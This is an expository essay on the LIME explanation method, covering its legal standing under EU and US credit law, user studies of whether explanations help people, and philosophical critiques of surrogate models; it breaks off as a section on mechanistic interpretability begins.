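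A bank could test for this by calculating the gap between the model's score and the surrogate's for every refused applicant, then checking whether the gap is larger for those who asked for an explanation. Average fidelity over all applicants could be high even if the surrogate matched the model poorly for most of those who asked.

Edwards and Veale concluded that relying on individual rights risks a "transparency fallacy", because most people lack the time and expertise to use an explanation. They preferred better design from the start, and agencies or charities able to examine a whole system.

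### The procedure "actually applied"

In 2017, it was unclear whether the GDPR gave anyone a right to have a particular decision explained. The phrase about obtaining an explanation appears only in a recital, which Edwards and Veale called a shaky foundation. The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, known in the case as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which later told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient. The Vienna court that had to enforce the ruling also saw clear signs that the information was wrong, because the score given to CK showed very good credit standing.

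That court appointed an expert, who listed what the company would have to disclose, including CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check all this, the company would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers. The expert's intervals are defined by the cut-off points in the company's own calculation. LIME also groups values into bins, but it takes them from the quartiles of a dataset, and the model may use quite different ones.

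The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced for them. The company must concisely and intelligibly explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough on its own. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

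The judgment does not settle whether a surrogate model can meet this standard, but arguably it can. The CJEU requires brevity, and any brief account of a complicated model has to simplify. The customer must also be able to understand which of her data the company used, and a clearly non-zero LIME coefficient is good evidence that the model uses a feature.

The argument against accepting a LIME list rests on the word "actually", because the decision came from the model and not the surrogate. Suppose a bank requires a repayment probability of at least 0.7, and its model gives an applicant 0.62 while the surrogate gives her 0.74. The surrogate's coefficients add up to an approval, so they can't be the reasons for her refusal. Even when the two agree, the coefficients summarise how the model scored thousands of invented applicants, and another choice of bins or kernel would have produced different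 coefficients. A LIME list therefore seems unlikely to be enough without evidence that the surrogate matches the model for this applicant.

Query access is more useful for the kind of statement that the CJEU suggested. The bank can enter the application again with an income of 45,000 instead of 38,000 and report the new result. That result comes from the model that made the decision, so fidelity is not an issue. Edwards and Veale list LIME among the methods for finding which changes would have altered a decision, but its default coefficients for tabular data compare ranges of values and don't show which changes would do this.

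A LIME explanation also covers only the function that the user queries, which may be just part of the decision procedure. If CK's score did come from the company's model, a perfect surrogate would have explained why her credit standing was very good. The reason for the refusal would have to lie elsewhere, for example in a different score or in a rule that turned scores into decisions.

The CJEU also ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law generally did. Firms therefore have less to gain from the workaround that Edwards and Veale proposed. The ruling also lets an authority with access to the real model check a surrogate against it, which the customer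 can't do.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation makes a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses creditworthiness, and the decision significantly affects a person. If that person asks, the organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on decisions made solely by automated means, Article 86 also covers cases where a loan officer makes the final choice. LIME can do little to explain the system's role, because querying the model doesn't show how closely the officer followed its score.

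It is not entirely clear when this right starts to apply. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. It did not amend Article 86 or give it a later date, so formally the article has applied since 2 August. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk, including those for credit, now apply only from 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same two dates without discussing Article 86.

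A bank could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so the right in Article 86 would not apply to any of them before then. An applicant could reply that the legislators postponed other articles by name but not this one. The bank's reading seems stronger because Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, but no court has settled the point. Even after December 2027, the Act will cover credit models already in use only if their design changes significantly. Until then, refused applicants in the EU will have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

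### Credit refusals in the United States

US law requires less explanation but has required it for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants a written statement of specific reasons, or to tell them how to get one. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the statement must give the principal reasons. According to the regulation's official interpretations, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not omit any factor that was a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

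These rules suit LIME better than the European ones do, because they require a list of factors rather than an account of the procedure. A clearly negative coefficient points to a factor that the model scored. The ban on omissions is harder to satisfy, because LIME can give a coefficient near zero to a feature that matters. Its top feature can also change from run to run, as it did for the sepsis network. A lender could hardly call a reason "principal" if running the software again would replace it.

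The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote in a footnote to its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". The bureau also stated in the circular that a lender can't defend itself by saying that its model is too complicated to understand.

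The CFPB withdrew that guidance on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It did not dispute the documents' reasoning and said it would consider reinstating some of them. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give applicants accurate reasons, but they have lost the only official statement of what this means for post hoc explanations. A guide by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

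A lender can check LIME's reasons more easily than an outside critic can, because it can query its own model as often as it likes. If the notice gives "high debts" as a reason, the lender can replace the applicant's debts with a typical amount and see whether the score rises. It can look for missing reasons by doing the same with features that LIME left out. Like occlusion, this check misses factors that would each be enough for a refusal, so the lender also has to test features in pairs. If the lender buys its scores, listing the factors that lowered the supplier's score is not enough by itself, because Regulation B requires the reasons for the lender's own decision.

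## Whether these explanations help people

A lender can send an applicant an accurate list of reasons that she misreads or can't use. Fidelity scores don't measure whether an explanation helps its reader, because they only compare a surrogate with the model it approximates. Researchers have therefore asked people to use explanations to choose between two models, predict a model's output, look for a flaw, or make a decision. LIME did well in the earliest of these tests, which were also the easiest.

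### The original experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments with people. Two of the experiments used the classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and relies on words such as "Posting" and "Host". The researchers trained a second version after removing many of these words by hand. They collected 819 web pages on each subject to test both versions outside the newsgroups.

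| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people choose the better of two classifiers when accuracy on held-out posts favors the worse one. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants. Each worker saw explanations for both classifiers side by side, with six words for each of six posts, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The workers were good at picking the better classifier, even with explanations from a simpler method that removes one word at a time. They did better with LIME, and much better when the posts were selected by SP-LIME rather than at random.

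In the second experiment, workers repaired the original classifier. Ten workers each read ten explanations, each listing ten words, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Retraining without those words gave ten new classifiers, one per worker. Five more workers then repeated the process on each new classifier, and after a third round there were 250 classifiers. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers never saw those pages and each took only 3.6 minutes per round. With SP-LIME, they removed about 200 words, and at least half of the workers agreed on 174 of them.

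The third experiment is the best known. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it labelled animals by their background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. The students answered some questions, then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

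| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so part of the change may come from the second look. The flaw was also very easy to find. The researchers had planted it, it filled a visible part of the picture, it has a common name, and nearly half of the students had already guessed it.

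The flaw in the newsgroup classifier arose by accident, which makes that test more realistic. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that participants in an earlier study had missed the problems in this dataset even after looking at many of a classifier's mistakes. LIME's lists therefore reveal problems that are hard to see in the raw posts. But the workers already knew that "Host" has nothing to do with God, and they only had to compare two classifiers. A bank usually has one model and no better one to compare it with.

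The same assumption is explicit in the paper's tests with simulated users. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to the review data and trained pairs of random forests that had nearly equal accuracy on validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on test data. SP-LIME led the simulated user to the better forest more often than the other methods. However, the simulated user was programmed to distrust every artificial feature it saw, so it did not have to work out which features were flaws.

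### Predicting the model's output

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output for a new input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates, using movie reviews and census records that a neural network sorted by income. In one version, the students studied 16 inputs with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 inputs with explanations and predicted again. In the other, they saw an input and its output and predicted the model's output for an altered copy, first without an explanation and then with one. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so students couldn't succeed by giving the true label.

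LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points, give or take about 9, from a baseline of about 71%. On movie reviews the gain was 1 point, give or take about 10. The census result was the only clear improvement among the ten combinations of method and data type, and with that many chances for a lucky result, it is encouraging but not strong evidence. Anchors, the rule-based method, gained 5 points on the census records and 2 on the reviews, but either gain could be noise.

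One of the failures shows how a LIME list can mislead a reader. The model rated this sentence positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The altered copy replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model's label changed to negative. LIME had listed all three original words, but each had a weight below 0.04, and the intercept was 0.91. The surrogate would still have returned 0.91 with every listed word deleted, so a reader had no reason to expect a change. A LIME coefficient for text measures the effect of deleting a word, but here the words were replaced.

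A more recent experiment separates the quality of the explanation from the skill of the reader. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people a task in which common sense was no help. Each item was a randomly wiggling curve with a short peak or valley added somewhere along it, and a simulated AI labelled the curve according to whether it had a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked the place the AI had supposedly used. For one group the heatmap covered the right place exactly. For three others, Baer and colleagues shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the right place. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's label for 20 more without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

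| Overlap of heatmap with the right place | Correct predictions | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would score 50%. At 70% overlap the heatmap was close to useless, and nobody in the two lowest groups got more than 75% of the answers right. The difference between the 85% and 100% overlap groups could be due to chance. Even with perfect heatmaps, some participants learned to predict the AI well while others stayed near 50%, a split that the average doesn't show.

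Baer and colleagues did not use LIME or a trained model, because they needed to know the correct explanation in advance. Their result still matters for LIME, which also presents explanations as heatmaps. A heatmap shows where to look without identifying what to look for, and a LIME user doesn't know whether a given heatmap is 100% or 70% correct.

Users' opinions are a poor substitute for such tests. Hase and Bansal's students gave LIME some of the highest ratings, 5.4 out of 7 for the census records and 4.8 for the reviews, but they were not noticeably more likely to predict correctly when they rated an explanation highly. Baer and colleagues found that ratings tracked accuracy only in the group with perfect heatmaps. In a small pilot study for *LIMEtree* (2020), a variant that uses a decision tree as its surrogate, every participant found LIME's explanations easy to use and the trees difficult,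 but the participants did better with the trees.

### Finding flaws that nobody has pointed out

For a developer, the most valuable explanation would expose a flaw that nobody suspects. To find the flaw, the developer has to read the explanation correctly and notice that something in it is wrong.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use interpretability tools. Each got a model of census incomes, a dataset with planted problems, and either the SHAP package or a tool that displays a generalized additive model. Such a model adds up one curve per feature, so people can inspect each curve. Kaur and colleagues left out LIME because it explains only single predictions, but SHAP's plots, like LIME's, show feature attributions.

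One of the planted problems imitated a careless way of filling in missing values. For 10% of the people with high incomes, the researchers replaced the true age with 38, the average. This made the model's predictions jump at 38, and the plots showed the jump. Only four of the 11 found it suspicious. One of the others wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Ten realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not suit the present, but only one noticed that the dataset listed the same employer under three names. On average, the 11 found 2.5 of the six problems and rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

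Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw plots with the feature names swapped, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident in the model, but they were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable and no less willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model more ready than not for deployment.

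The jump at age 38 was at least visible on the screen. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied a harder problem, a flaw that the user doesn't know to look for. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some of the classifiers relied on an artificial signal that the researchers had added to the training pictures. The researchers warned one of the two groups of participants about such signals.

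The study compared three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad is a feature attribution method based on gradients, TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names, and influence functions list the training examples that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median rating, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
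|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked without a warning, because no group clearly rejected the flawed model. That is slightly harsh on SmoothGrad and TCAV, since people who saw those explanations gave the flawed model a 3 and the sound one a 4, while people without explanations gave both a 4. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital or a bank needs a clearer judgment from its reviewers.

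The researchers also examined the explanations themselves, on X-rays of children's hands. They had pasted a hospital's tag onto every training image of a child before puberty, and the model learned to use it. The gradient-based methods highlighted the tag when an X-ray carried it, but they also tended to highlight it when explaining a model that ignored it. LIME should make this mistake less often, because a feature that the model ignores gets a coefficient near zero.

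Like the attribution methods, LIME can't highlight the tag in an X-ray that doesn't have it, so a user who inspects only such images will miss the flaw. None of those methods reliably exposed a model that relied on a blurred background. LIME would probably struggle too, because a blurred patch already looks much like its average colour, so painting it over with that colour changes little.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is less pessimistic, arguing that some explanation methods may help to detect unknown spurious correlations. But its evaluation tests only the methods, and how people read the explanations is a large part of the problem. In the 2026 experiment by Baer and colleagues, 31 of the 51 participants with perfect heatmaps named a wrong pattern, such as a trend in the curve or the position of the highlighted area, even though they had seen the right place marked in every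 item. The students in the husky experiment did far better because snow is easier to name than a peak in a noisy curve.

Feature attributions are better suited to checking a suspected problem than to discovering one. Adebayo and colleagues advise users to collect inputs that contain the suspected signal and explain the class that the signal should favour. A hospital that suspects its model relies on the tags in X-rays would run LIME on tagged images and see whether the patch with the tag gets a large coefficient. It could also erase the tag and query the model again, which tests the suspicion without a surrogate model.

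### Better decisions and over-reliance

Most people who see an explanation at work are making a decision with the model's prediction as advice, rather than auditing the model. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled the results of 27 articles on decisions of this kind, all with right and wrong answers. The effects below are standardised mean differences, which are the difference in average accuracy between two groups divided by the spread (standard deviation) among participants.

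| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanations against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with explanations against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – feature attributions only | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – studies with low risk of bias only | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – studies with high risk of bias only | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the first effect is about 8 points and the second about 1.4, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the prediction rather than the explanation. Feature attributions were not significantly better than examples or counterfactuals (changes that would flip the prediction). The weaker studies reported larger gains. Without the four at high risk of bias, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. Haag left out studies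 in which people predict the model's output, so these figures don't contradict the gain that Hase and Bansal found on census records.

A gain in average accuracy can also hide over-reliance, which means following the model's advice when it is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 80% of cases and a loan officer follows it 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. With two possible answers, she is right in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases. If explanations make the model look more convincing and she follows it 95% of the time, her accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77%, but she catches only 5% of the model's errors instead of 10%.

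The evidence on whether explanations reduce over-reliance on a model is mixed. Baer and colleagues cite some studies in which they did, and others in which explanations made people follow the model more often whether or not it was right. Cau and Spano (2025) found both effects in one experiment. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of single predictions reduced over-reliance among people who score low on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The same explanations increased over-reliance among people who score high, so a firm that gives all its staff the same explanation may help some and mislead others.

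Whether explanations help also depends on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier studies in which people classified texts with the help of an AI. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions when the task was to spot deceptive texts. Explanations helped little when the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, because people could work out almost everything in them by reading the text. For example, an explanation may correctly highlight "superb" in a review, but English speakers already know that the word is positive.

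Explanations seem to affect trust more than they affect accuracy. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and its users' trust in it. Whether more trust is desirable depends on the system. In the husky experiment, the explanations helped by reducing people's trust in a flawed classifier.

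These averages could underestimate what people might learn with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that only 10 of 74 studies of people working with AI gave participants feedback on whether their decisions were right. Without feedback, a loan officer can't learn which explanations to trust. In the experiment with the curves, participants got feedback during practice, and the group with perfect heatmaps was clearly above chance by the seventh item. But none of the 74 studies compared people with and without feedback, so how much it would help is unknown.

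### Mistaking the model for the world

One respondent in the survey by Kaur and colleagues saw a plot in which being widowed counted towards a prediction of high income. The respondent approved, reasoning that widowed people are more likely to inherit. The plot described how a model used a column in a dataset, but the respondent took it as a fact about widowed people.

Researchers make this mistake in published papers. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* reports a review of more than 700 business papers that cite SHAP or LIME, of which 150 used one of the methods to explain a model. In 42% of those 150, researchers drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. They typically claimed that a feature raises or lowers an outcome, matters more than another feature, or is among the most important causes of variation. Park and Kim, for instance, used SHAP values to infer which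 smartphone features customers prefer. Sánchez-Franco and Rey-Tienda used them to infer what satisfies hotel guests, and advised managers to plan their services accordingly.

Such a claim is safe only if the explanation describes the model correctly and the model describes the world correctly. LIME's list for the newsgroup classifier correctly showed that the model used "Posting" as a sign of atheism, but the word has nothing to do with being an atheist. The error is obvious in this case, but a marketing analyst who finds an odd feature at the top of a list of reasons why customers leave may well mistake it for a discovery.

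The business-research study generated data from simple linear rules, so that the true effect of every feature was known. It trained black-box models on the data, explained them with SHAP and with LIME (bins turned off), and compared the explanations with the true effects. The explanations typically didn't match the effects, often not even in sign, and the match got worse as the number of features grew. The mismatches occurred even when the features were independent and the model predicted well.

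For SHAP, part of the reason is that a Shapley value compares a feature's value with the average and doesn't measure the model's slope. Suppose guests are happier in hotels with friendlier staff. A hotel with less friendly staff than average then gets a negative score for friendliness, and a manager who reads this as "friendliness lowers satisfaction" would be wrong. If the model is linear and the features are independent, dividing the score by the difference between the feature's value and its average gives the slope. For f = 2x at x = 0.3, where the average of x is 0.5, that is −0.4 / −0.2 = 2.

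This correction improved the match for SHAP, and increasing some of LIME's settings improved it for LIME. Averaging the explanations of several accurate models also showed promise, but combining SHAP with LIME did not help. None of the remedies removed the problem, and the study recommends using such explanations only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by other means.

Even a correct slope would not show a manager what to change. Suppose guests who find a fruit basket in their room give higher ratings, but the hotel puts baskets only in its suites. A model can use the baskets to predict ratings, and LIME can report this faithfully, even if a basket in an ordinary room would not raise ratings. The hotel can test this by putting baskets in randomly chosen rooms and comparing their ratings with those of the other rooms.

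## What a model's responses leave out about its computation

LIME calculates its coefficients from the altered inputs, their weights, and the model's outputs for them. If two models return the same output for every input, LIME therefore gives them the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if they compute those outputs in different ways. The explanation can't show how either model arrives at its outputs. Critics conclude that LIME describes how a model responds to inputs but not how it computes its responses.

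### Same answers, different calculations

Suppose two programs each take two numbers, a and b, and return the larger. One compares the numbers and picks the winner. The other makes no comparison and calculates

(a + b + |a − b|) / 2

where |a − b| is the gap between the numbers. Adding the gap to the sum turns the smaller number into a second copy of the larger, so half the total is the larger number. For 7 and 3, this gives (10 + 4) / 2 = 7.

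If LIME replaces a removed number with 0, both programs return 7 for the pair (7, 3), 7 for (7, 0), 3 for (0, 3) and 0 for (0, 0). With equal weights, the coefficients for both programs are (4 + 7) / 2 = 5.5 for a and (0 + 3) / 2 = 1.5 for b. Shapley values, Anchors and every other pedagogical method also can't distinguish the two programs, however many queries they use.

If the two programs agree on every input, most users have no reason to care which one they have. The difference matters to someone who wants to modify the program or use it on untested inputs. On a real computer, these two programs disagree on some inputs. Standard arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so for a = 1 and b = −10¹⁷ the comparison returns 1, but the formula loses the 1 to rounding and returns 0. A million tests on ordinary numbers would not have revealed this, but someone reading the code could have seen where to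 look.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, makes a similar point about AI safety. Two models with identical responses may rely on very different computations, one using features that hold up in new conditions and the other using brittle shortcuts. If a shortcut fails in new conditions, the models do respond differently there, but the tests missed it. Since every real test is finite, the same-answers argument in practice covers models that agree on all the inputs anyone has tried.

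### Different answers, same coefficients

LIME also loses some information in the responses. The next table compares the model from the "not good" example with a model that adds a fixed amount for each word.

| Text | "Not good" model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.675 |
| "good" | 0.9 | 0.725 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.225 |
| "not good" | 0.1 | 0.275 |

With equal weights, LIME gives both models coefficients of +0.05 for "good" and −0.45 for "not". Yet adding "good" after "not" lowers the output of one model by 0.3 and raises the output of the other, which is additive and has no interaction between the words, by 0.05. The additive model's outputs match those of the surrogate that LIME fitted to the first model, so LIME returns the same coefficients for both.

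A user with query access can detect this difference, because the surrogate's R² is 1 for the additive model and only 0.63 for the other. Rerunning LIME with the narrower kernel would also change the other model's coefficients but not the additive model's. For a ten-word text, though, LIME summarises 1,024 possible outputs in ten coefficients and an intercept, so a great many models share any given list of coefficients. A method that models interactions, such as SPEX, can recover some of what the list leaves out, but no such improvement would distinguish the comparison from the formula.

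### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people making decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment should use models they can read instead of trying to explain black-box models.

Part of her case is that a surrogate can't be completely faithful to the black-box model, because a perfect one would make the model unnecessary. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. This objection to LIME is weaker than it may seem, since a bank can compare the surrogate's output with the model's for the applicant in question.

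Rudin's more important objection is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different features. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, a surrogate based on race could still imitate such a model fairly well. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica mistook a surrogate's features for the model's own when it analysed COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

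LIME is less vulnerable to this error than a surrogate fitted to real records, because it varies each feature independently, so features the model ignores get coefficients near zero. Using realistic samples would avoid impossible applicants but reintroduce some of the correlations that cause the problem Rudin describes.

Rudin suggests calling such outputs "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The term fits LIME's coefficients, which are weighted averages of the model's outputs. She also shows that heatmaps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" in a photograph of a dog look essentially the same. The heatmaps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

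Rudin's alternative is most convincing for tables with meaningful features. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers about each defendant, and Rudin reports that a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts reoffending equally well. When her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms they tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. A bank should therefore try a readable model before it buys an opaque one and adds LIME. But her advice is of little use to an applicant, who can't choose the bank's model, or to a firm that needs a chatbot, since nobody has a readable model that can summarise a credit file.

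### A map with an unknown edge

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, accept surrogates but want people to treat them as approximate scientific models. They quote the statistician George Box's maxim that all models are wrong but some are useful. Newtonian physics, for example, is accurate enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Similarly, a surrogate can be reliable near one input and misleading elsewhere.

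To use an approximate model safely, people have to know where it works. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Mary Hesse between the ways a model is known to match its subject, the ways it is known not to match, and the ways that remain unknown. For example, the narrower fit to "not good" is close to the model for the review itself but far off for the empty text. A reader who sees only the two coefficients cannot tell these cases apart. For a 50-word review, nearly all possible versions fall into the unknown group because LIME never queries the model on them.

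One of their examples shows why a single weight can mislead. Someone who hears that a creature has six legs and four wings may decide it is a bee. If it turns out to have three wings, it is probably a bee that has lost one, but if it has two, it may well be a fly. The effect of losing a wing depends on how many are already missing, so no single weight for "wings" describes this reasoning.

Mittelstadt and colleagues see a practical use for surrogates among experts who understand their limits. Within its range, a surrogate can answer many "what if" questions, whereas an ordinary explanation covers one event. But the range is easy to misjudge. They themselves write that the weights from methods such as LIME can in some cases be read as sensitivities, meaning the change in output per small change in a feature. With the LIME package's default bins, that reading fails even for a straight line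 such as f = 2x.

### What, why and how

Another response to the critique is to ask which question LIME was supposed to answer. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, adapts a scheme that David Marr developed for explaining vision and other kinds of information processing. It separates four questions:

- What does the system do? The answer gives the outputs that go with each input.
- Why does it do that? The answer relates inputs and outputs to the world, for example by showing that a loan model tracks applicants' place of birth.
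- How does it do it? The answer gives the steps between input and output.
- Where do the steps happen? The answer names the physical parts that carry them out.

The two programs that find the larger number have the same "what" and "why" and differ only in "how". Zednik argues that people can answer "what" and "why" by "looking out" at the system's environment, while "how" and "where" require looking inside the system. He suggests that LIME may help with "what" and "why". In the husky experiment, for instance, it helped students see that the classifier was tracking snow.

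Zednik also expects different people to need different answers. A refused applicant or an auditor mainly wants to know which facts about the applicant counted and whether it was legitimate to use them. A developer who has to repair the model needs to know how it works. He imagines a loan model that has formed an internal category roughly equivalent to "foolhardy" and puts an applicant in it because of an unusual combination of facts in her file. LIME could list some of those facts, but it could not show the developer that the model combines them into a category, which may affect many other applicants too.

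*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026), however, follows a tradition in the philosophy of science in which researchers explain why something happens by explaining how it happens. On this view, the reason for an output is the chain of internal events that produced it, and a list of influential inputs is at best a starting point.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "why". Zednik uses it to ask about the relation between the model and the world, and Rabiza uses it to ask about the process that leads to the output. A refused applicant who asks "why?" could mean either, or could want to know what would have changed the decision. The EU's phrase about the procedure "actually applied" is similarly ambiguous, because "procedure" can mean the criteria or the steps.

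### Useful falsehoods

The critique also depends on the assumption that an explanation can't provide much understanding if it works differently from its subject and sometimes fails to match it. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, gives good reason to doubt this. It relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature as if the molecules had no effect on one another. They do affect one another, and the more complicated van der Waals equation accounts for this, but a student who learns the simpler law still understands something real about why heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure inside.

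Some idealisations are more extreme. Vampire bats feed other bats that have failed to find blood, and biologists have explained this with a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. These false assumptions remove complications that would hide the long-term benefit of sharing.

Like the ideal gas law, LIME can be defended as a simplification that is inaccurate but helps people understand what it describes. Each of its simplifications misrepresents the model in some way, but a weighted sum is simple enough to follow, zero weights mark the features the reader can disregard, and fitting the surrogate near one input isolates the pattern that matters to one person.

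This defence is a good answer to the claim that simplified explanations can never provide understanding, but it does not show that a particular LIME list provides any. Engineers know at which pressures and temperatures the gas law breaks down, while LIME's users rarely know when its explanations do. Where the gas law holds, the forces it omits are negligible, whereas LIME can give a zero to a feature on which the model depends heavily. The defence also assumes that LIME concentrates on small changes to the input, which the public package does not do by default. Finally, the gas law explains pressure without tracing the path of any molecule, so the analogy supports LIME as an account of what a model does but not of how the model does it.

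### Changing an input is an experiment

LIME's evidence is more than correlation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) sets out the interventionist account of causation, on which X directly causes Y if some change to X would change Y while everything else stayed fixed. A bank can test almost perfectly whether income affects a model's score by running an application again with only the income changed. If the score rises, income is a cause of it. Few experiments on people or animals are as clean, because researchers cannot return a subject to exactly the same state and try again.

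Zednik accepts in a footnote that changing an input is a form of intervention, though he expects changes to the internal steps to have wider and more systematic effects. Changing the input is enough for many purposes. If the applicant wants to know what a higher income would do, querying the model with that income gives the answer, however the model computes it. The impossibility theorem about attribution scores does not affect this kind of test, since it concerns what a reader can infer from the scores alone. LIME's weakness is that it averages the results of thousands of such tests into a few numbers.

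Well-chosen inputs can test ideas about how a model works. Psychologists use false-belief tasks to find out whether a child understands that someone else can be mistaken. In 2023, Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3, an early large language model, did about as well on these tasks as nine-year-olds. It might have been reasoning about other minds, or it might have picked up the pattern from the many examples in its training text. Tomer Ullman then changed the tasks slightly, so that they still required the same reasoning, and the model did much worse.

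Millière and Buckner use this case to argue, correctly, that responses are insufficient evidence about mechanisms. But the evidence against the flattering interpretation also consisted of responses. Changing the input can rule out a proposed mechanism that predicts the wrong answer, but it can't distinguish between mechanisms that predict the same answer.

### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal computations, usually with the aim of describing them as steps that people can follow. It is the modern form of decompositional explanation. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a study of the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku on the Transformer Circuits Thread. They broke the model's internal activity into "features", called internal features here because they are recognisable patterns of activity inside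 the network, not facts in the input.

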